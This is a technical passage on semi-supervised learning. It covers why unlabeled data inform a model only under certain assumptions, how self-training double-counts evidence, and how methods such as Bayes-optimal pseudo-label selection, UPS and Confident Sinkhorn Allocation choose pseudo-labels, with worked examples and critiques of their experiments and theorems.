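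This result applies to neural networks trained in the usual way, because they output class probabilities for a given image and a Gaussian prior on their weights does not depend on which images exist. The exact posterior from 250 labeled photographs would therefore be the same whether there were 50,000 unlabeled photographs or none. The large gains of methods such as FixMatch must come from what they add to the model, such as the requirement that a distorted image keep its label.

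### Assumptions that make unlabeled inputs informative

The argument fails when the same parameters govern both inputs and labels, as in a generative model, which describes how each class produces its inputs and derives the class probabilities from that description. Suppose class A produces inputs around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B, which is equally common, produces inputs with the same spread around either 2 or 4. The best boundary lies at 1 if B is centered on 2 and at 2 if B is centered on 4. An unlabeled input at 4 has a density of 0.027 in the first case and 0.200 in the second, so it multiplies the odds that B is centered on 4 by about 7.4 and shifts the expected boundary toward 2.

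Liang and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a regression, where the label is a number. They drew 175 points from a mixture of three normal distributions and hid the label of every point whose input lay outside −1 to 1. Adding the unlabeled inputs gave clearly better predictions than the labeled points alone. Their Gibbs sampler alternately draws the missing labels from the current model and new parameters given all the labels. It redraws the missing labels in every pass, so no guess becomes permanent.

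Seeger points out, however, that when unlabeled inputs vastly outnumber labeled ones, a generative model's likelihood may rise more from a better description of the inputs than from better class probabilities. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio tested a generative model on two classes drawn from bell-shaped distributions in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labeled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabeled ones. Although the model had the right form and its fitting started from the true parameters, its error averaged 15.6% over 75 settings, compared with 14.9% for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on the labeled examples alone. The generative model did best only with 100 times as many unlabeled as labeled examples. When 2% of the points were outliers, it did worse than logistic regression at every sample size, and adding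 unlabeled data first lowered its error and then raised it.

Seeger's alternative keeps the ordinary classifier but lets the prior on $\theta$ depend on $\mu$. A typical prior favors functions that change smoothly everywhere. Under the low-density assumption, it makes more sense to require smoothness only where inputs are common. Unlabeled inputs show where those regions are, so they narrow the prior before any labels are observed. If the assumption is false, they narrow it around the wrong functions. Seeger warns that such failures occur unexpectedly in practical problems. He adds that for any fixed semi-supervised method, it is easy to construct data on which ignoring the unlabeled examples, or simply clustering them, works better.

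Lawrence and Jordan, in *Semi-supervised Learning via Gaussian Processes*, also from 2004, turned the low-density assumption into a probability model. Their classifier assigns each input a hidden score, with one class at the negative end, the other at the positive end and a "null category" in a band between them. The model assumes that no unlabeled example comes from the band, so observing an unlabeled input rules out a score there. If the score was probably positive already, its distribution narrows and the input in effect receives a label. If the distribution was centered on the band, the probability moves out to both sides and the variance goes up. The model has then learned that the boundary should not pass through this input, but not which class the input belongs to. A pseudo-label can't express this because it always commits to a class.

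Lawrence and Jordan tested the model on 1,214 handwritten digits, all threes or fives, with between 1.25% and 20% of them labeled. With more than 2.5% labeled (about 30 digits), it clearly beat the same kind of classifier trained on labels alone, as well as two support vector machines, one of which also used the unlabeled digits. Below that, both support vector machines did better, because the estimate of one of the model's settings sometimes failed badly. Lawrence and Jordan caution that they did not tune the support vector machines thoroughly.

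Grandvalet and Bengio express the assumption as a prior that favors parameters under which the classes overlap little, measured by the entropy of the predicted labels. The parameters then maximize

$$C(\theta)=\sum_{\text{labeled}}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{unlabeled}}H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the assumption. They point out that self-training, in a form that earlier researchers had analyzed, optimizes this criterion with $\lambda=1$. Someone who uses pseudo-labels is therefore adopting a prior belief that the classes are well separated, and a rather strong one, with no way to weaken it.

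In simulations with bell-shaped clouds, the entropy prior lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, while logistic regression with every label known had an error of 10.4%. The gain was largest when the classes barely overlapped. In another simulation, the true boundary cut through the middle of both clouds, so the low-density assumption was false. The generative model's error rose steadily as unlabeled data were added, but the entropy method did about as well as training on labels alone, because cross-validation on the labeled examples set $\lambda$ close to zero. On 375 photographs of seven facial expressions, with a tenth of them labeled, the error was 52.0% with the entropy prior and 53.6% without it, a difference within the spread of the results.

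*Unlabeled Data Help in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives a theorem that instead assumes the inputs lie on a low-dimensional curved surface. With a suitable prior built from enough unlabeled inputs, the posterior converges to the true function almost as fast as any method could. Here too, the unlabeled inputs affect the posterior through the prior, and the guarantee holds only if the inputs do lie on such a surface.

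### Datasets that people have already cleaned

Aitchison (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation*, derives the value of unlabeled data from the way people build datasets. Suppose $S$ annotators label each image independently, and the builders keep it only if all of them agree. The presence of an image in the set is then evidence about its class probabilities, even after someone hides the label. If the class probabilities are $p_c$, the annotators agree with probability

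$$\sum_c p_c^{\,S}.$$

With one annotator the sum is 1 for any parameters, so an unlabeled input changes nothing, as shown earlier. With two annotators and the example above, the probability of agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 under hypothesis 1 and 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 under hypothesis 2. Knowing that the image was kept therefore multiplies the odds in favor of hypothesis 1 by 1.41, or by 1.97 with three annotators. Like the entropy prior, this evidence favors whichever hypothesis makes clearer predictions, but it comes from how the data were collected rather than from a general belief about classes.

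Aitchison tested this with simulated annotators, 100 labeled points and up to 1,600 unlabeled ones. The labels came from a randomly generated "true" network, and points the annotators disagreed on were a separate category in the likelihood. Adding more unlabeled points improved predictions on test data when there were two or more annotators, but didn't help when there was only one.

This account helps explain why semi-supervised methods tend to work better when the unlabeled data come from the original, curated training set. Standard CIFAR-10 experiments hide most of the labels in a fully labeled dataset, so every "unlabeled" image has already passed human inspection. Images taken directly from a hospital archive or the web have not been through that inspection, and on this reasoning a method tuned on CIFAR-10 should gain less from them.

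### Recording a prediction as if it were an observation

Self-training labels an image with the model's own prediction. In the two-hypothesis example, the averaged probability of class A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, so the pseudo-label is A. If we update the weights as though a person had supplied this label, the weight of hypothesis 1 rises from 0.80 to 0.72/0.78 = 0.92. Each label A multiplies the odds for hypothesis 1 by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so 4:1 becomes 12:1. If five images have the same probabilities and all receive the label A, the odds go from 4:1 to 4 × 3⁵ = 972:1, a weight of 0.999.

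Nobody has looked at the five images, so the only evidence is still the labeled data that produced the 4:1 odds. Hypothesis 2 should still have a one-in-five chance of being right, but self-training has counted the same evidence again with each image. This is a simple form of confirmation bias, and it occurs even when the posterior is exact and the arithmetic is correct. Better estimates of parameter uncertainty cannot prevent it if the next round treats pseudo-labels as data.

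Drawing the label at random from the averaged prediction avoids the bias on average. With probability 0.78 the draw is A, and the weight of hypothesis 1 becomes 0.923. With probability 0.22 it is B, and the weight becomes 0.08/0.22 = 0.364. The average is 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364 = 0.80, the starting weight. But if we keep every drawn label and continue with new images of this kind, the weight of hypothesis 1 approaches 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the other 20%. Redrawing the labels, as the Gibbs sampler does, prevents this.

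Using the full averaged probabilities as the target instead of a single class reduces the double counting but does not remove it. The table compares the effect of one image under each treatment, starting from a weight of 0.80.

| Treatment of the image | Odds for hypothesis 1 multiplied by | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled, prior independent of the inputs | 1 | 0.80 |
| Entropy prior with $\lambda=1$ | 1.33 | 0.84 |
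| Two annotators agreed, label hidden | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Soft target, 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B | 1.54 | 0.86 |
| Recorded as A | 3 | 0.92 |
| Label drawn from the prediction | 3 or 0.14 | 0.80 on average |

A label multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give it. If both give class A a probability of 0.95, the label A leaves the odds unchanged. If they give 0.99 and 0.97, it multiplies the odds by 1.02, and if they give 0.99 and 0.23, by 4.3. Images on which the plausible models agree are therefore the safest to label, and their labels provide the least evidence about which model is right. A filter that accepts only these images limits self-reinforcement because the accepted labels carry almost no information about the parameters.

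Such labels may still help in practice because a trained network is usually one setting of the parameters rather than an average over the posterior. In the example, the best-fitting hypothesis alone gives class A a probability of 0.90, while the posterior average gives 0.78. Training a single network on the averaged predictions can bring it closer to the average by transferring knowledge that the posterior already contained.

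### Selection as a decision problem

Rodemann, Goschenhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection*, apply decision theory to the choice of pseudo-labels. In Bayesian decision theory, someone chooses among actions without knowing the state of the world, assigns a utility to every combination of action and state, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Here an action is the choice of one unlabeled example $x_i$, which already has a pseudo-label $\hat y_i$ from some model. The unknown state is the parameter setting $\theta$. The utility is what Rodemann and colleagues call the pseudo-label likelihood, the probability of the labeled data together with the new pseudo-labeled example:

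$$u(i,\theta)=p\bigl(D\cup(x_i,\hat y_i)\mid\theta\bigr).$$

Their theorems follow from taking the average of $u$ over $\theta$. If the average uses the prior, the expected utility is $p(D\cup(x_i,\hat y_i))$, the pseudo marginal likelihood. If it uses the posterior, the result is the pseudo posterior predictive:

$$p\bigl(D\cup(x_i,\hat y_i)\mid D\bigr)=\int p\bigl(D\cup(x_i,\hat y_i)\mid\theta\bigr)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

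An example that maximizes this quantity is Bayes-optimal for the stated utility. A third theorem covers the "max-max" rule, which uses the most favorable parameters instead of averaging over them. This rule selects the example with the highest likelihood, and Rodemann and colleagues reject it as wishful thinking.

If labels are independent given the parameters, the prior version of the rule ranks examples by the confidence of the averaged prediction. The utility factors into $p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\hat y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$, and averaging it over the prior gives $p(D)\,p(\hat y_i\mid x_i,D)$, where $p(D)$ is the same for every candidate. Like other confidence scores, the ranking does not measure whether the hypotheses agree.

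The posterior version counts the labeled data twice, once in the utility and once in the posterior, which can change the image it picks. Suppose the two hypotheses started with equal weights and the labeled data were four times as likely under hypothesis 1. Hypotheses 1 and 2 again give image 1's pseudo-label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and both give image 2's pseudo-label a probability of 0.80. The prior version weights the hypotheses 4:1, which gives 0.78 for image 1 and 0.80 for image 2, so it picks image 2. The posterior version in effect weights them 16:1, which gives 0.86 for image 1 and 0.80 for image 2, so it picks image 1, on which the hypotheses disagree.

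Rodemann and colleagues notice the repeated count but argue that it doesn't affect comparisons between candidates. They reason that adding one example moves the best-fitting parameters by an amount of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labeled examples, so the extra term hardly varies from one candidate to the next. They also checked small $n$ numerically. The argument assumes a smooth likelihood with a single sharp peak, which is less safe to assume when there are very few labels.

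### The approximate criterion

The integral has no closed form for most models, so Rodemann and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, here to estimate the area under a peak instead of to draw networks. Let $\tilde\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the labeled data counted twice plus that of the candidate, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the point where it peaks. Near the peak they replace $\tilde\ell$ with a parabola, whose exponential is a bell curve with a known area:

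$$\int \exp\Bigl[\tilde\ell(\tilde\theta)-\tfrac n2(\theta-\tilde\theta)^{\top}\mathcal I(\tilde\theta)(\theta-\tilde\theta)\Bigr]d\theta
=e^{\tilde\ell(\tilde\theta)}\Bigl(\frac{2\pi}{n}\Bigr)^{q/2}\bigl|\mathcal I(\tilde\theta)\bigr|^{-1/2}.$$

Here $q$ is the number of parameters and $\mathcal I$ is the observed Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. Taking logarithms, dropping every term that is the same for all candidates and replacing the double count with a single one leaves the criterion

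$$\ell_{D\cup(x_i,\hat y_i)}(\tilde\theta)\;-\;\tfrac12\log\bigl|\mathcal I(\tilde\theta)\bigr|\;+\;\log\pi(\tilde\theta).$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the labeled data and the candidate at the refitted parameters, and it is high if the candidate fits in with the labels. The middle term corrects for the width of the likelihood peak and is lower when the peak is narrower. The last term is the log of the prior $\pi$ at the new parameters, which drops out if the prior is flat. Suppose a model has one parameter and a flat prior. Adding candidate a gives a log-likelihood of −20.0 with a curvature of 1, while adding candidate b gives −19.8 with a curvature of 2. Candidate a scores −20.0 and candidate b scores −19.8 − 0.35 = −20.15. The rule chooses a, although b fits better at its peak, because b's good fit holds over a narrower range of parameters.

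In logistic regression, an example with predicted probability $p$ contributes to the Fisher information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at $p=0.6$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The curvature term therefore tends to penalize examples near the decision boundary, which constrain the parameters most. As in the two-hypothesis example, the rule tends to favor pseudo-labels that carry little information about the parameters.

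The Bayesian correction matters most when labels are few, because with many labeled examples the likelihood term outweighs the other two terms and the criterion turns into the max-max rule that Rodemann and colleagues reject.

### What "optimal" means here

The theorem holds for one utility, the pseudo-label likelihood, and the result depends mostly on that choice. This likelihood is high when an example, with the label the model gave it, fits what the labeled data already suggest. It doesn't measure whether the label is right or how accurate the refitted model will be on new data. Rodemann and colleagues call it a natural probabilistic choice, which is fair, but that doesn't make it the only reasonable one.

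Replacing the utility with its logarithm can change which image we select. Suppose hypotheses 1 and 2 have weights 0.8 and 0.2. They give one image probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, and both give a second image 0.80. If we use probabilities as utilities, the first image has a slightly higher expected utility, 0.802 compared with 0.80. If we use log probabilities, the second image is clearly better, at −0.22 compared with −0.61. The logarithm penalizes disagreement between the hypotheses, which a plain average ignores. It also removes the repeated count of the labeled data $D$, because when labels are independent, $D$ contributes a separate sum that is equal for all candidates.

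A simpler utility equals 1 if the pseudo-label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected value is the confidence of the averaged prediction, which gives the prior version of the rule a second justification when labels are independent. Someone who mainly wants correct pseudo-labels has a good reason to use that version.

When a learner averages its predictions over the exact posterior, the averaged prediction already has the lowest expected log loss on any new input, as judged by its current posterior. Training on a pseudo-label therefore can't lower that expected loss, and a utility based on learning would give every pseudo-label a value of zero or less. Selecting pseudo-labels can help only a learner that doesn't average exactly, such as one that keeps a single fitted model, and this result doesn't describe how such a learner improves.

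### Tests on small classification problems

Rodemann and colleagues tested the rule with logistic regression and with generalized additive models, which replace the straight-line effect of each input with a smooth curve. They used simulated data and eight two-class datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. They hid 80% or 90% of the labels and averaged accuracy over 100 repetitions. In each step, the algorithm refits the model once for every remaining candidate and adds the best one to the labeled data with its pseudo-label. They compared the rule with selection by the model's probability for its predicted class, by the variance of the prediction, and by the plain likelihood, and with training on the labeled data alone.

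Rodemann and colleagues had written beforehand that the rule should beat the usual criteria when the model has many parameters relative to its data and starts out poorly. They expected it to do worse when the initial model is already good, because distrusting a good model discards useful information. The rule beat the standard criteria on harder tasks with many features, such as the sonar and EEG data. Selecting by probability did better on the easy banknote and breast cancer data, and the methods performed about equally well on the mushroom and ionosphere data. The researchers take the abalone result as a reminder that self-training needs a reasonably good starting model.

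One result contradicts the explanation. The rule performed best on the car data but not on ionosphere, although the two have nearly the same ratio of parameters to data and the supervised model did worse on the car data. The number of parameters relative to labels is therefore only a rough guide to when the rule will perform best.

The simulations used 60 parameters and four sample sizes:

| Sample size | Most accurate if each method stops at its best point | Most accurate after all examples have labels |
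|---|---|---|
| 60 | Bayesian rule | Bayesian rule |
| 100 | Bayesian rule | no pseudo-labels |
| 400 | Bayesian rule | Bayesian rule |
| 1,000 | probability score | probability score |

Achieving the results in the middle column requires knowing the test accuracy during training, which no practitioner does. At a sample size of 100, the Bayesian rule came first in that column, but ignoring the unlabeled data was better than running the loop until every example had a pseudo-label. Rodemann (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Selection is a Decision Problem*, counts the rule's lack of settings to tune as an advantage. The rule does avoid a confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide when to stop adding pseudo-labels, and that choice can determine whether self-training helps.

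When Rodemann and colleagues gave the rule an informative prior based on the process that generated the simulated data, it clearly beat the other criteria. They note that this is unsurprising, since the other criteria cannot use such knowledge. As they had predicted, the plain likelihood rule usually stayed closest to the model trained on the labeled data alone, but it improved accuracy considerably on the ionosphere and breast cancer data.

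### Several models, shifted inputs and several priors

Averaging over parameters still assumes a single model. *In all LikelihoodS* extends the decision problem by replacing the single likelihood with the likelihoods of several models. If there are reasons to trust some models more, the utility is a weighted sum of the likelihoods. Otherwise, one can discard only the examples that are worse than some other example under every reasonable way of combining the likelihoods. For nested models, the paper proposes a filter that it describes as Occam's razor in reverse. The filter starts with the full model, keeps the examples above a threshold, and repeats this with simpler and simpler models, so the remaining examples are ones that simple models can also explain.

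In simulations, selecting unlabeled data with several models raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Another test used measurements of 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit, with 80% of the labels hidden and a separate model for every combination of measurements. This version outperformed all the other selection methods over 40 repetitions.

Another extension in *In all LikelihoodS* considers every label the example might have, but still adds the example with its predicted label. On the banknotes it did worse than using no pseudo-labels. The paper suggests that alternative labels are not worth considering when the supervised model is already right about 97% of the time. The version that weights all labels equally may have a more basic problem. The probabilities of the possible labels add up to 1 under any parameter setting, so with independent labels every candidate has the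 same utility when it is computed exactly. This is again the result that an unlabeled input carries no information, and any ranking comes from errors in the approximation. Weighting the labels by their predicted probabilities removes the tie.

Selection also changes the distribution of the inputs. If a rule favors easy examples, the training set fills with them and no longer resembles the population, a problem known as covariate shift. *In all LikelihoodS* proposes scoring each candidate twice, once with the current training set and once with a hypothetical set built by random selection, but does not test this in its experiments. Rodemann (2024), in *Towards Bayesian Data Selection*, suggests using the Bayes criterion, which is a probability, as the chance that an example enters the training set, and weighting each example by the inverse of that chance to correct the imbalance. Rodemann warns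 that such weights can make estimates very variable and that nobody has yet established guarantees for them.

The last extension deals with doubt about the prior. In *Semi-Supervised Learning guided by the Generalized Bayes Rule under Soft Revision*, Dietrich, Rodemann and Jansen (2024) replace the single prior with a set of bell-curve priors whose centers differ. For each candidate, they compute the pseudo posterior predictive under the least favorable prior, then choose the candidate with the highest value. If the set is very broad, a prior that contradicts the labels could determine the choice, so they first drop every prior under which the labeled data are less than $\alpha$ times as probable as under the prior that fits them best. For example, if three priors give the data probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the first two remain.

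Planning for the worst case penalizes disagreement between hypotheses. Suppose the remaining priors lead to posterior weights for hypothesis 1 between 0.5 and 0.8, and we rank images by their averaged prediction. The average ranges from 0.60 to 0.78 for the image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and is always 0.75 for an image to which both hypotheses give 0.75. The disputed image ranks higher under a single posterior with a weight of 0.8, but the image on which the hypotheses agree ranks higher under the worst-case rule.

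Dietrich and colleagues compared the method with eight others on simulated data and three UCI datasets (banknotes, cars and mushrooms), using logistic regression throughout. The method was consistently among the best, particularly on the real data and when few examples had labels. On simulated data, only this method and selection with several models reliably beat training on the labeled data alone. The researchers found no clear pattern in which values of $\alpha$ work well, so users have little guidance in setting it.

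### The cost of refitting, and neural networks

The rule takes a lot of computation because the algorithm refits the model for every candidate and then adds only one of them. With $m$ unlabeled examples, labeling them all takes $m+(m-1)+\dots+1=(m^2+m)/2$ fits. For 1,000 unlabeled examples this is 500,500 fits, which is manageable for logistic regression. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would require about 1.25 billion fits, each of which would mean training a network. A large network would also need a simplified Fisher information matrix.

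The experiments in *In all LikelihoodS* avoid refitting by computing the likelihood from the labeled data alone, leaving out the candidate. This makes the likelihood term the same for all candidates, so only the curvature term differs between them. Adding many examples per round would also save computation, but the theorems cover only the choice of a single example, and a good batch need not consist of the individually best examples.

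Rodemann's two short papers, from 2023 and 2024, list Bayesian neural networks among the models on which the team tested the rule, but give no accuracy figures for them. The detailed results are for two-class problems and models with at most a few dozen parameters. Deep networks have far more parameters than labels. By the team's reasoning, the rule should help most in that setting, but refitting also takes the most computation there and the single-peak approximation is least reliable.

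## Keeping only the pseudo-labels on which sampled models agree

The rule of Rodemann and colleagues requires refitting a model for every candidate, which takes too much computation for a deep network. It takes less computation to sample a few networks once per round and keep only the pseudo-labels on which they agree. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) does this with Monte Carlo dropout in a method called uncertainty-aware pseudo-label selection (UPS).

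They blame the weak results of ordinary pseudo-labeling on poor calibration, which lets wrong predictions pass a confidence threshold. On several datasets, they found that the expected calibration error of subsets of the unlabeled data fell as the dropout passes agreed more closely. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the passes may agree mostly on easy images, where confidence and accuracy are both near 1 and the gap between them is bound to be small.

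### The acceptance rule

Let $p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for an unlabeled example, and $u(p_c)$ the standard deviation of that probability over ten passes with a dropout rate of 0.3. UPS selects a label for class $c$ when $g_c=1$, where

$$g_c=\mathbb 1[u(p_c)\le\kappa_p]\,\mathbb 1[p_c\ge\tau_p]+\mathbb 1[u(p_c)\le\kappa_n]\,\mathbb 1[p_c\le\tau_n].$$

The first product selects positive labels, which assign the example to the class, with $\tau_p=0.7$ and $\kappa_p=0.05$. The second selects negative labels, which rule the class out, with $\tau_n=0.05$ and $\kappa_n=0.005$.

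The limit on the standard deviation is strict. If nine passes give a class 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.057 and UPS rejects the label, although the average is 0.97. If the tenth pass gives 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.042 and UPS accepts it. The confidence threshold of 0.70 is less lenient than it looks next to FixMatch's 0.95, because UPS softens its probabilities by temperature scaling with a constant of 2. With two classes, this turns 0.95 into 0.81, and the threshold of 0.70 corresponds to an original probability of 0.84.

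Negative labels let UPS use images that have no acceptable positive label. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.55 for cat, 0.42 for dog, and less than 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. If the passes agree closely enough on those eight, the image gets eight negative labels. The loss is the average of $-\log(1-\hat y_c)$ over the excluded classes, where $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the network in training gives to class $c$. The network learns that the image shows no truck or ship without having to choose between cat and dog. Photographs that contain several kinds of object need negative labels anyway, since each class may be present or absent independently.

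The first network trains only on the labeled set. In each round, the latest network labels all the unlabeled data from scratch, UPS selects some of these labels, and a new network with random starting weights trains on the labeled examples and those with selected labels. The loop ends when the number of selected labels stops changing. Relabeling everything lets the method drop earlier mistakes, and starting from random weights discards weights that had adapted to them. The new network still learns from its predecessor's labels, so it can repeat earlier errors.

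UPS also balances the selected pseudo-labels across classes during the first ten rounds on CIFAR-10. Without balancing, a first round with 1,000 labeled images selects 3,734 automobiles but only 1,065 cats. Balancing raised the final accuracy from 88.77% to 91.86% with 1,000 labels, and from 93.14% to 93.64% with 4,000. This relies on CIFAR-10 having equal numbers of each class, whereas a practitioner with raw data would not know the class proportions.

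### How much accuracy the rule gains

Rizve and colleagues used 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 49,000 unlabeled ones. In the first round, 72.03% of all pseudo-labels were right, compared with 77.44% of those selected by confidence. UPS accepted 20,217 positive labels, of which 94.87% were right, so the next network trained on about 1,000 wrong labels, compared with almost 14,000 when all pseudo-labels were used. After ten rounds, UPS accepted positive labels for 93.12% of the unlabeled images, and 90.29% of these labels were right. Most of the remaining 3,371 images had negative labels, 6.57 each on average.

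The ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, gave these test errors:

| Version | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 27.66% | 16.65% |
| All pseudo-labels, no selection | 22.60% | 12.94% |
| Selection by confidence | 16.50% | 10.02% |
| Selection by dropout-averaged confidence | 13.68% | 8.09% |
| Confidence and agreement, no negative labels | 9.46% | 6.64% |
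| Full method | 8.14% | 6.36% |

With 1,000 labels, averaging over the dropout passes reduces error by 2.8 points, and adding the limit on disagreement reduces it by another 5.5. With 4,000 labels, adding the limit reduces error by only 1.7 points.

Rizve and colleagues present UPS as a general method that does not require knowing how to distort an input without changing its label. On UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions, it reached 39.4% accuracy with a fifth of the data labeled, compared with 37.0% for ordinary pseudo-labeling and 36.3% for Mean Teacher, a consistency method. However, the CIFAR-10 results in the table come from training with strong image distortions. Without them, UPS had an error of 28.14% with 1,000 labels, which was better than Mean Teacher's 30.62% under the same restriction but much worse than the 8.14% UPS reached with distortions.

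Some methods of the time were also more accurate than UPS on images. With the same Wide ResNet architecture and 1,000 labels, UPS had an error of 7.95%, compared with 5.73% for ReMixMatch, which trains on strongly distorted images with targets from weakly distorted ones. With 4,000 labels, the errors were 6.42% and 5.14%. The older MixMatch also did slightly better than UPS in both settings. With 250 labels, UPS had an error of 15.90% on a different, 13-layer network, about three times FixMatch's error with the same number of labels.

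### Whether parameter uncertainty explains the gain

Rizve and colleagues tried replacing dropout with random crops and flips of the image. The network's weights then stay fixed over the ten passes and only the input changes, so the standard deviation measures sensitivity to the input, not uncertainty about the parameters. With 1,000 labels, the error was 8.28%, compared with 8.14% for dropout. This difference is negligible, since repeated runs of UPS had a spread of 0.15 points. With 4,000 labels the gap was 0.36 points. DropBlock, a form of dropout that switches off contiguous regions of the feature maps, did worse than the crops and flips, at 9.76%, although Rizve and colleagues did not tune its thresholds. The benefit seems to come from rejecting labels that change under small perturbations of the weights or the image.

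The limit on disagreement may also act as a stricter confidence threshold. Probabilities near 1 have little room to vary, so a limit of 0.05 on the standard deviation will mostly admit very confident predictions. The results on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels fit this reading. They show the accuracy of the first set of selected pseudo-labels:

| Selection rule | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
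|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 54.92% | 58.75% | 64.18% |
| Confidence, calibrated | 64.75% | 70.48% | 77.18% |
| UPS | 83.16% | 83.37% | 83.09% |

Raising the confidence threshold makes almost no difference to UPS, which suggests that the limit on the standard deviation does nearly all the filtering. For the other two rules, accuracy was still rising at a threshold of 0.9. Rizve and colleagues concede that some higher threshold might match UPS, but argue that it would be hard to find and unlikely to carry over to other datasets. UPS does have a practical advantage, because its thresholds, chosen on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, worked on the other datasets with little change, and any limit on the standard deviation below 0.1 gave a similar test error. But showing that disagreement provides information that confidence doesn't would require comparing the two rules at settings where they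 accept the same number of labels, and the paper does not report such a comparison.

The rule can also accept one image and reject another when both are equally likely to be mislabeled. In the earlier four-network example, the ambiguous image and the disputed one both have an average probability of 0.80. UPS accepts the ambiguous image, because its standard deviation is zero, and rejects the disputed one. A fifth of the labels on images like the accepted one would still be wrong, so agreement between networks does not protect against noise in the data.

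### Testing the gap between the two leading classes

A fixed threshold judges each class probability separately. Nguyen, Husain and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Sinkhorn Allocation for Pseudo-Labeling*, instead compare the two most likely classes and then distribute the labels over all examples jointly. Their method, CSA, trains $M$ models and computes for each example

$$T=\frac{\bar p_1-\bar p_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/M}},$$

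where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities of the two leading classes and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations across the models. This is Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ. CSA rejects the example if $T$ is below 2.

UPS and CSA both use variation across models, but they can reach opposite decisions. The disputed image from the four-network example has $T=0.6/0.233\approx2.6$, so CSA accepts it, while UPS rejects it by a wide margin. CSA also accepts an image to which every model gives 0.52 and 0.48, because the variance is zero. $T$ also grows with the square root of the number of models. If the gap is 0.10 and both standard deviations are 0.30, $T$ is 0.5 with five models, 1.1 with 20 and 2.4 with 100. The test therefore checks whether there are enough models to tell which class has the higher average probability, and that class may still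 be wrong nearly half the time.

On tabular data, CSA trains 20 boosted-tree models with different settings, such as learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3 and tree depths from 3 to 20. The uncertainty is over models, but it reflects the designer's choice of settings as well as the shortage of labels. On images, CSA uses dropout passes, as UPS does, so the uncertainty is over parameters.

CSA then assigns labels by optimal transport, a way of matching two sets with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for giving example $i$ the class $k$ is $-\log\bar p_{i,k}$, and each class has limits on how many examples it can receive. Suppose a model gives four images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for cat and the rest for dog, and the limits require two cats and two dogs. The assignment with the lowest total penalty labels the last two images as dogs, although the model gives cat the higher probability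 for both. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds an approximate solution by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until the totals match the limits. CSA takes this step from *Sinkhorn Label Allocation* (2021), which shows that plain pseudo-labeling is the special case with no limits on the classes and a label for every example.

CSA sets the limits at 0.9 and 1.1 times each class's share of the labeled data. These limits can be too tight when labels are scarce. One of the medical datasets has 45 labeled examples. If a class makes up 40% of the population, its share of a random sample of that size is typically off by about seven percentage points, while the limits allow only four.

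### A theorem about wrong pseudo-labels

Nguyen and colleagues support CSA with a theorem on how uncertainty affects pseudo-labeling. Each class $k$ produces inputs in a bell-shaped cloud around a center $\mu_k$, with a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in dimension $j$. The learner estimates the center as the average $\hat\mu_k$ of the $\tilde n_k$ unlabeled inputs with pseudo-label $k$. The indicator $I^k$ is 1 if such a label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The theorem states that the total error $\sum_k|\hat\mu_k-\mu_k|$ is at most $\delta$ with a probability of at least

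$$1-2\sum_k\sum_j\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\delta^2\tilde n_k}{8\sigma_j^2}\Bigr)-\sum_k\frac{4\,\mathrm{Var}(I^k)}{\delta^2}\,\bigl|\mu_k-\mu_{\setminus k}\bigr|,$$

where $\mu_{\setminus k}$ is the center of the class that the wrongly labeled inputs come from. Nguyen and colleagues call $\sigma_j^2$ aleatoric and $\mathrm{Var}(I^k)$ epistemic uncertainty, and conclude that less of either makes a good estimate more likely.

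This "epistemic uncertainty" involves no distribution over parameters. If a fraction $a$ of the labels are right, the variance of the indicator is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.09 at both 90% and 10% accuracy.

The bound also cannot hold as stated. Suppose there are two classes and every pseudo-label is wrong. The variance is then zero, so the bound implies that with enough examples the estimates get as close to the true centers as we like, but each estimate actually approaches the center of the other class. The same problem arises when only some labels are wrong. With centers at 0 and 2 and a tenth of the labels wrong, the estimates approach 0.2 and 1.8, and adding unlabeled examples does not correct this. The proof misses this shift because it drops a constant term when rewriting the average. Wrong labels harm the estimates mainly through the error rate, and the theorem gives no reason to think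 that a t-test between classes measures that rate.

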